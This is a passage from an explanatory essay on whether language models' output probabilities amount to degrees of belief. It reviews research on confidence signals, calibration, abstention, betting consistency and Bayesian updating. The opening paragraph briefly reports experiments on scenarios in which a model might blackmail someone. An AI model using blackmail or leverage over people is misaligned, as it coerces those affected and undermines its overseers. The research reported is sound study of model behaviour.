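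The effect of a sentence in the model's reasoning also depends on how it got there. Macar and colleagues tested scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into its reasoning. Sentences that they wrote or copied from other contexts changed the outcome little, while sentences with the same meaning that they selected from the model's own output at that point had much larger effects. An experimenter who types "Alder" into a response may therefore get a different result from one who waits for the model to generate it.

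*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a related difference in post-trained models. Five models generated responses to the same 20 prompts, and the researchers then measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions on all the responses. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not show it.

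Part of the explanation involves surprise, the model's log loss on the token it has just received. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended tokens of varying probability to a text and found that more surprising tokens led to higher entropy at the next step. They also found internal states that track surprise, and pushing the model towards those for high surprise raised its entropy.

For the Marlow split, "Alder" has a surprise of 0.51 nats and "Birch" 0.92. A model of this kind should be somewhat less certain of its next words after sampling "Birch" than after sampling "Alder". The next step has no access to the final logits, but the network evidently can compute something related to them, so some information about the split remains after sampling. This information is not specific to Marlow, because an unusual synonym is also surprising, even when the model has no alternative answer.

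### Whether the probabilities drift

A Bayesian can't expect new evidence to move her credence in a particular direction. If she expected to be more confident in Alder tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale:

expected next credence = present credence

Suppose a model gives "Alder" 60%, writes down one answer and then answers the same question again. If its probability for "Alder" rises to 90% after it has drawn "Alder" and falls to 30% after it has drawn "Birch", the expected next probability is:

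0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66

The model's probability therefore rises by 6 points on average, although the model has received no new information about Marlow. Its probability after "Birch" would have to fall to 15% to balance the rise to 90%.

| Alder after drawing "Alder" | Alder after drawing "Birch" | Expected next probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 66% |
| 90% | 15% | 60% |
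| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% |

A model with two conflicting mechanisms, each certain of its own answer, can pass this test in two ways. If the model selects a mechanism at random for each question, with the same 60/40 odds, the probability of the first answer stays at 60%. If it keeps using the mechanism it selected first, the probability goes to 100% in 60% of cases and to 0% in the rest, which also averages 60%. So passing the test does not rule out conflict.

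Failing the test does not establish conflict either. People's credences often violate the laws of probability, and a habit of copying earlier answers can cause drift by itself. Suppose each answer in the text adds 1.5 to its own log-odds. Alder then goes from 60% to 87% after "Alder" and to 25% after "Birch", for a weighted average of 62%. Repetition would cause this drift whatever produced the original 60%.

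For this test, researchers also have to measure the probability of "Alder" when the model answers the question again. The chance that the current response will *end* in "Alder" can't drift on average if the model draws each word at its own probabilities, because that chance is by definition the average over all the possible next words.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. They prompted Llama for 100 answers to the same question, one letter per line. After each answer, they read the exact probabilities of the options for the next one. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Early drift also appeared across a larger set of 50 questions. Starting the list with five answers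 the model had given separately to the plain question greatly reduced the drift, as did further training to make its early predictions match its later ones.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief from the start but can't access it until it has given several answers. Their own accuracy figures for Llama make this doubtful:

| Benchmark | Asked once, directly | Repeated answers, no seeds | Repeated answers, five seeds |
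|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |

The settled probabilities were much less accurate than the model's immediate answer, which would be odd if they represented its real opinion. The long instructions and the growing list of letters may instead have disrupted the model's use of what it had learned. Less drift also did not reliably mean better calibration. With five seeds, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.176 to 0.128 on TinyMMLU but rose from 0.127 to 0.197 on CommonsenseQA.

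The prompt's instruction to sample each answer independently and ignore earlier ones also limits the conclusions. A model that followed it perfectly would keep the same probabilities throughout, so the early drift may show only that the models are poor at producing independent random samples on request. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that settled averages do not prove coherence either, because upward drift after some sequences of answers can cancel downward drift after others.

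### Drift in written reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same principle to the confidence that models express while they reason. A separate model rated the confidence in the text on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers fitted a line to the ratings:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

For a Bayesian, M is zero. He et al. found positive values across many models, prompts and subjects, meaning the models tended to move further towards the side they started on. On questions with known answers, predictions were less accurate when M was higher.

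Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite. Five leading models chose a series of experiments, saw the results after each batch, and overreacted to the new data, most strongly after the first batch. The difference may come from the tasks, since Akke and colleagues note that earlier studies had found entrenchment only where models had rich prior knowledge and no new data.

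Akke and colleagues also identified an error in the usual way of calculating M. Suppose a credence stays at 60%, but each measurement is randomly 10 points too high or too low. A first measurement of 70% will tend to be followed by a lower one, and a first measurement of 50% by a higher one. This makes M negative, which looks like overreaction even though the credence hasn't changed. The overreaction remained after they corrected for this. Random error of this kind lowers M, so it can't explain the positive values that He and colleagues found.

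The same problem would affect anyone who estimated the Marlow probabilities from a few dozen draws. Kim and colleagues avoided it by reading the probabilities directly. The studies by Akke and colleagues and by He and colleagues measured beliefs that a model expressed in words or choices, so they provide little evidence about whether an output probability of 60% is a credence.

### Changing the wording of the question

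Rewording a question can distinguish two models that look identical when a researcher pools their answers. Suppose a researcher writes 18 versions of the Marlow question with the same meaning. One model gives Alder 60% on every version, while another gives it 95% on 11 versions and 5% on the other seven. Both average 60%, so if the researcher draws one answer per version, each model is expected to produce about 11 "Alder" answers and seven "Birch" answers.

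To tell them apart, she has to separate the variation within each wording from the variation between wordings. If p is the probability of Alder on one version, then:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between versions

The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. For the steady model, all of it comes from variation within wordings. For the other model, 0.0475 comes from within wordings and 0.1925, or about 80%, comes from differences between wordings.

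If the researcher can read the output probabilities, this takes one run per version. If she can only sample, she needs many draws for each. With 10 draws per version, the steady model's share of "Alder" would vary by about 15 percentage points by chance alone, so shares of 40% and 80% would not be unusual. She can subtract the expected chance variation, but with a single draw per version she cannot separate it from real differences between versions.

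The swing between 95% and 5% suggests that the wording determines which record of Marlow the model retrieves, as it might if the two records were separate fragments in Lewis's sense. In that case, there is little doubt on any single prompt, and the 60% average reflects only which prompts the researcher chose. With nine versions of each type, the average would have been 50%. Keeling and Street mention that researchers could deal with rewording by combining answers over several wordings, but add that this would need its own justification as a measure of credence.

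A steady 60% fits the credence reading better, since a degree of belief should not depend on phrasing. It is also mild evidence against a conflict between strong mechanisms, because a small change in either one can easily shift the split. If contributions of +6 and −5.595 produce the split, a wording that strengthens only the first by 10% raises the probability of Alder from 60% to 73%. If the contributions are weak, at +0.2 and +0.205, the same change leaves it at 60%.

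A stable 60% across wordings does not by itself prove that the model has a credence. A new wording might strengthen both mechanisms together, and raising their contributions of +6 and −5.595 by 10% each moves Alder only to 61%. Pretraining could also produce 60% for every wording if Alder appeared in 60% of the relevant texts however they were phrased. The researcher could test whether the 60% depends on opposing mechanisms by removing the mechanism for Birch and repeating all 18 questions. If Alder then rose to nearly 100% on every version, the 60% would have depended on that opposition, though the balance between the mechanisms might still serve as a degree of belief.

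## Whether models use a degree of confidence in what they say and decide

If a model's 60/40 split over Tessa Marlow's university is a credence, it should also guide what the model says and decides.

### What later steps can read

The sum that leaves the final layer is used only to pick the next token. No attention head reads that sum, because a head reads earlier positions only as they were when they entered its own layer. A head in layer 20, for example, reads what earlier positions held after layer 19 and adds its result at the current position, where the rest of layer 20 and the layers above can use it. Information inside the network can therefore pass to later positions and higher layers, but never back to lower layers. It can reach the first layer again only through the text, as a sampled token.

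This is a problem for a split that forms late. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the even split for people with two biographies appeared only after layer 40. When the model writes a later word, a head in layer 45 can pick up the partly formed balance, but only three layers remain, which leaves little computation for working out that a plaque needs checking. The model could instead look up both records again for each new question, though the new balance might differ from the old one. It could also write "I'm about 60% sure" in its response, which would make the estimate available to every layer when it writes later words.

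Some components act on the split before the computer draws a token. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues identified neurons in the last feed-forward block that make the output more or less peaked by changing the scale of the network's final normalisation. If the network divides its final vector by 3 instead of 2, every gap between logits shrinks by a third, the Marlow log-odds fall from 0.405 to 0.27, and Alder's probability drops from 60% to 57%. These neurons work like a temperature control inside the network, so they don't change which university is more likely. To be useful, they need a signal from elsewhere about when the model should be less sure.

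### Where a stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal. Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states, in words or numbers, when asked. The model might work this out only when asked, or it might routinely assess each answer and retrieve the assessment later.

The researchers tested this mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer, ending in a colon. The network's processing at the line break can't depend on the request, which comes later. Adding a "high confidence" vector there still raised the model's stated confidence, and adding the opposite vector lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the same kind of change worked best in layers 30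 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it had no effect.

The researchers also moved the network's internal state at the line break from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, even though the question and answer text stayed the same. Swapping states between two high-confidence questions had no such effect, so the state carries information about confidence, not just the content of an answer.

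In a last test, with a shorter prompt, they blocked attention from the final colon to chosen parts of the text. Blocking attention to the question and the answer changed the stated rating about 10% of the time, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention to the line break changed it about 21% of the time. This suggests that the model stores an assessment just after its answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating, although the effects are modest and the information may also travel by other routes. The assessment also forms early enough for dozens of layers to use it, unlike the late split in GPT-2 XL.

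By contrast, steering, restoring or blurring the network's state at the position just before the answer had no effect on the stated confidence. The final state at that position produces the logits of the answer's first token, so it is where the 60/40 split in the Marlow example appears. Measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38% in one analysis and about 75% in another. The stated confidence is therefore not simply a readout of the answer's token probabilities.

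Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, a richer process than reading off token probabilities. But stated confidence was slightly worse than the average token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.71 against 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of what the stored assessment adds may be bias, such as a tendency to sound sure about familiar subjects.

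For Marlow, the model would make this assessment after writing "Alder". If the record for Birch still has an effect at that point, it could lower the stated confidence, which would then reflect the conflict between the records. If writing either name suppresses the record for the other, the model would state equally high confidence after "Alder" and after "Birch". A researcher could test this with one of the models that Pham and colleagues trained on contradictory biographies, if any of them can still follow instructions. The test would compare the confidence the model states about people with one biography and about people with two.

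### Why stated confidence is often too high

Stated confidence also has its own distortions. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced them in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the prompt with the correct one and watched how the rating changed. They traced the cases where the rating fell sharply, meaning the model had rated its own wrong answer well above the correct one.

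To measure whether a model leaned toward high or low ratings before it wrote a number, the researchers subtracted the average logit of six low ratings, such as 20, from the average logit of six high ones, such as 85. They then searched more than 500,000 connections between parts of each model for those that raised this difference. Removing the top 3,000 connections cut the difference by 74% to 79%. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

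Zhao and colleagues also reduced the overconfidence by steering ten of these components. On questions about less well-known subjects, this lowered Llama's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.063 and the average squared gap between the rating and the outcome (a version of the Brier score in which lower is better) from 0.495 to 0.146. Stronger steering lowered the calibration error further, to 0.020, but raised the squared gap to 0.161. It apparently brought the average rating closer to the model's accuracy but made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

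If a small set of components inflates the confidence a model reports, two models with the same 60/40 split in their output probabilities could report 60% and 95%. Neither number would show whether the split is a degree of belief or a conflict between mechanisms.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A model can also act on its confidence by declining to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this in four stages in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. First, models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to decline. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, using other questions to rescale it to match accuracy. In a separate run, they asked each model how confident it was in its answer.

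In the second stage, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained on 56.6% of them. Its probabilities from the first stage helped predict which ones. A probability 10 points higher made it about 12 points less likely to abstain, and when the probability was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The effect of this probability was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or any feature of its wording. The pattern also held in Gemma 3 27B and in larger models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

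The third stage tested causation by steering Gemma on 500 questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers estimated that 67% of this effect came from a shift of probability away from the abstain option and towards the best real answer, and another 26% from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

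These results are weaker evidence for a separate state of confidence than they seem. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering vector by contrasting questions on which the best answer scored far above the abstain option with questions on which it scored only slightly above. The vector may therefore act directly on the abstain option. The 67% figure has a similar weakness. In this experiment, Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every real answer. Shifting probability from abstaining to answering will therefore reduce abstention almost by definition, whatever causes the shift.

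Gemma was not very selective about which questions it declined, either. As the steering moved from one extreme to the other, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering changed only which questions Gemma answered, it got about 51% of the added questions right. The gap between 59.2% and 51% would be much bigger if Gemma had declined the questions it was going to get wrong.

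In the last stage, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the probabilities from the first stage still predicted its choices. But it was far too cautious. When its first-stage probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the opposite fault when the prompt gives penalties instead of a threshold. The models tested mostly kept answering under high penalties, even though their stated confidence was informative enough to support much better decisions about when to answer. For example, suppose a right answer about Marlow earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining earns nothing. A model with a credence of 0.6 in Alder should abstain, because answering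 has an expected score of 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.

Both kinds of confidence affected abstention in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. Stated confidence and the rescaled output probability correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and in all four models each helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for the other. In Gemma, the network's state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in output probability. This seems to conflict with the finding that stated confidence does not depend on that position. The multiple-choice format may explain the difference, because the prompt lists every option in advance and the network can start comparing them before it answers.

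A model's confidence can differ from its output split. A model might assign 60% probability to Alder, say it is 90% confident, and abstain because of something that neither number fully reflects. Even if the model has a degree of belief that guides what it does, the 60% may not measure it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder hold that if a model has a credence in a claim, a single hidden number should account for its stated probability, its bets and its practical decisions about that claim. They do not treat any one of these outputs as the belief.

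They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

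For every case, each model gave 16 answers to separate prompts. One was a probability, two were ratings on five-step scales, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. The second offered a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. The third said that missing the disease was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. A reasoner who cares only about the expected result should answer yes to all three when the probability is above 20%.

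The hidden number, z, lies between 0 and 1. For each type of decision, the researchers fitted two constants, a and b:

log-odds of taking the action = a + b × (log-odds of z)

They required b to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. They also fixed the scale by setting z equal to the average probability that the model would state. Suppose a bet gains 2 points if Marlow studied at Alder and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worth taking when the probability of Alder is above 33.3%. With a = 3.47 and b = 5, the model accepts the bet 99.6% of the time if z is 0.6, half the time if z is 0.333, and 32% of the time if z is 0.3. With a larger b, the acceptance rate would change more sharply around the threshold.

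The researchers estimated z for new cases from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction ranks two cases in the right order, with 0.5 as chance. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for small models. For the strongest models, they remained accurate even when the researchers had left out a type of decision or a whole domain when fitting the formula.

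Smolin and Wilder refitted the data for all nine models in all three domains with two hidden numbers per case instead of one, and the predictions were nearly identical. If the models had used one degree of belief to state probabilities and another to make decisions, the second number should have improved the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs together. Stated confidence is therefore a better guide to decisions than the experiments on abstention suggest, though the models and tasks were different.

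These results count against the version of the conflict reading in which a model has only committed mechanisms and nothing that registers the balance between them. Such a model should act like the office with two certain clerks, where a coin picks the clerk for Alder 25% of the time. The office accepts 25% of bets on Alder at any odds, because the clerk for Alder takes every bet and the other clerk takes none. Someone with a credence of 0.25 instead accepts bets that are worth taking if the probability of Alder is above 5%, 10% or 20%, and refuses one that is only worth taking if it is above 33.3%. The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved more like this person, with thresholds close to those in its instructions.

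But the results do not rule out conflict between mechanisms, because several mechanisms could contribute to one number. One might respond strongly to a patient's age and another, in the opposite direction, to the absence of diabetes, while a later component used the total. That total would work as a credence, as in the case of the biographer with two documents. The experiment also put the evidence in the prompt, whereas the model would have to recall both of Marlow's universities from memory. A single number might therefore describe how a model weighs a patient's symptoms but not how it handles contradictory records from its training.

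The prompts also asked the models to reason in writing before answering. A model could therefore form the probability that guides its decision as it writes, for example by writing "about 25%" and then comparing that with the threshold. In a separate experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases in every domain, then state a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities stated for the same case came from differences between the passages. An output split measured before any reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to the belief a model acts on afterwards.

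The experiment with passages also shows that the hidden number reflects more than the facts of the case. Any system that responded to obvious risk factors would rank an elderly diabetic above a healthy 30-year-old in every kind of output, so those facts alone could make its stated probabilities match its decisions. But decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities stated after the same passage than from those stated after a different passage about the same case. The model could still have got the number from its own written reasoning.

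### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less consistency in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for the probability of future events, then showed it the current price on a prediction market and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. The share of bets placed on the side that the model's own probability favoured never exceeded 79%, and for the GPT models it was often below half.

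Deference to the market can't explain why a model would bet on the wrong side. Suppose a model gives an event 70% and the market price implies 80%. A ticket that pays if the event happens is overpriced by the model's estimate, so the model should bet against the event. If it trusts the market and moves to 75%, it should bet less, but still against the event. The model might instead bet on the event because it thinks the event will probably happen, without comparing 70% with the price. That mistake doesn't show that the model lacks a belief about the event. Most of the models passed a warm-up with a fair coin, but the warm-up could not reveal this mistake because neither side of the coin was more likely.

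Pal and colleagues ran two other tests, one in which models could use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer and one in which a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were generally somewhat more likely to search or back down when their confidence was lower, but for a few combinations of model and confidence measure, the use of search had almost no relation to confidence. Better-calibrated models did not reliably act more consistently with their confidence. Across all the tests, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, a rough figure because it comes from so few models. A model's 60% confidence can therefore be a good guide to its accuracy and still have little influence on what it does.

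The disagreement with Smolin and Wilder comes partly from what each study measured. Concordance depends only on the order of the cases. Suppose a model accepts a bet only when z is above 50%, although the odds justify it above 20%. Its bets would still follow z perfectly and score well on concordance, but many would contradict the probability the model states. Smolin and Wilder found this kind of shift in weaker models, which often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision without one. The shift largely disappeared in the strongest models, which are newer than those in the betting study.

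*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also found a smaller gap between stated beliefs and decisions in stronger models. Adding a model's decisions to its stated beliefs improved predictions of the true outcome by an average of 15% for a Llama model and by 5% to 6% for a GPT model, so the stated beliefs left out some relevant information that the models used in deciding.

### Do model beliefs obey the laws of probability?

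Other tests compare a model's probabilities with each other. A model that gives "yes" 60% for Alder and 55% for Birch in separate chats, and treats these as fair prices, will pay $1.15 for two tickets that together return exactly $1. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets like this, which loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses Dutch books to test whether a model's probabilities are consistent within one chat and across several.

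They also test how models change their beliefs in response to evidence. Without written reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. They did far better when they could reason in writing and run code, and recent models calculated the exact answers when the prompt supplied the necessary probabilities. This shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule to numbers it has been given, but it is weaker evidence that the model would update its own beliefs about Marlow that way.

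*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's updates with those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that Marlow studied at Alder and 40% that she studied at Birch. It then reads a letter that it estimates has an 80% chance of existing if she studied at Alder and a 20% chance if she studied at Birch. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Alder should rise to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08), or 86%. If the model raises it only to 70%, it has updated too little. Chen and colleagues call this kind of departure from Bayes' rule the information processing gap.

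The size of the gap depended on how the model took in the evidence. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rule of thumb often led to better results than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities misrepresent the world, so correct reasoning from them leads to poor answers. An incoherent update can therefore reflect knowledge that the stated 60%, 80% and 20% leave out, which is a problem for the credence reading.

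Two other studies found less inconsistency under some conditions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* tested base models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated with beliefs decoded from inside the network. In the early rounds of an interaction, the decoded beliefs changed in a much more Bayesian way than the stated ones, but this advantage did not last.

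Coherence can also be a matter of degree. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 12 models to estimate whether each model treated a claim as true, false or neither. They tested single claims about cities, medicines and words, and conditional statements such as "Given that Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway." At most 0.21% of the pairs they tested obeyed the laws of probability exactly, but the typical correction needed was small, between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points per probability.

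They define the stability of a belief as the share of other claims, among those the model does not reject, that leave the belief's probability above a threshold. Two beliefs with the same probability can differ in stability. A model might assign the same high probability to Paris being in France and Oslo being in Norway, but not reject the claim that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable.

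To test whether stability affects behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user disagree with each one three times. The less stable belief shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. A 60% probability that rests on two strong, opposing records of Marlow might be an unstable belief in this sense. Dies and colleagues can't confirm this, because they used probes and did not look for rival mechanisms.

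### Two verdicts on the same evidence

Whether this behavior amounts to belief depends partly on what a belief is. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder take this definition from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, and their test measures how well a model meets it. On this view, highly capable models have degrees of belief, at least about patients, Werewolf players and survey experiments. The small models have them to a lesser extent or not at all.

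For an interpretationist, whether the model has a credence about Alder depends on whether its bets, its advice about the plaque and its answers to related questions all fit one number, however many mechanisms produced the 60%. If they fit 0.85 better than 0.6, then on this view the model's credence is 0.85 and the output split is a poor measure of it. The findings on betting and updating count against belief only where they show that the model's behaviour is unpredictable, and a model that always demands better odds than it should is still predictable.

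This view needs some limit on the explanations it allows, because an observer who attributes enough odd preferences could make any set of choices look rational. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by using a very simple formula and testing it on decisions not used to fit it. But "well enough" has no agreed threshold, so a concordance of 0.8 might satisfy one interpretationist and not another.

Representationalists also require a belief to be a state inside the system that represents a claim and helps to cause behaviour by doing so. The mentalist view of credence and the standard of use that Herrmann and Levinstein propose both fit this view. The best evidence by this test is the assessment that Gemma stores after its answer, because researchers could change the model's stated confidence by moving that assessment from one question to another. However, the assessment concerns how good an answer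 is. To treat it as a credence that Marlow studied at Alder, a representationalist would want the same intervention to change the model's bets and its advice about the plaque, as well as its stated confidence.

The evidence that models use the split itself is weaker. Changing the network's state at the position that produces the split did not alter the stated confidence. Steering at the corresponding position changed how often Gemma abstained, but the steering vector may have acted directly on the option to abstain. So a representationalist can accept that models have internal states of confidence and still deny that a 60/40 split is one of them.

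The two views can also disagree about the same model, as behaviourists and mentalists can about two well-balanced mechanisms. Suppose a model stores an accurate probability of 0.6 in its middle layers but does not use it when placing bets. If the stored number affects the model's behaviour elsewhere, a representationalist might say that the model has a credence of 0.6 but fails to use it when betting. An interpretationist who sees only erratic bets would have no reason to attribute that credence to the model.
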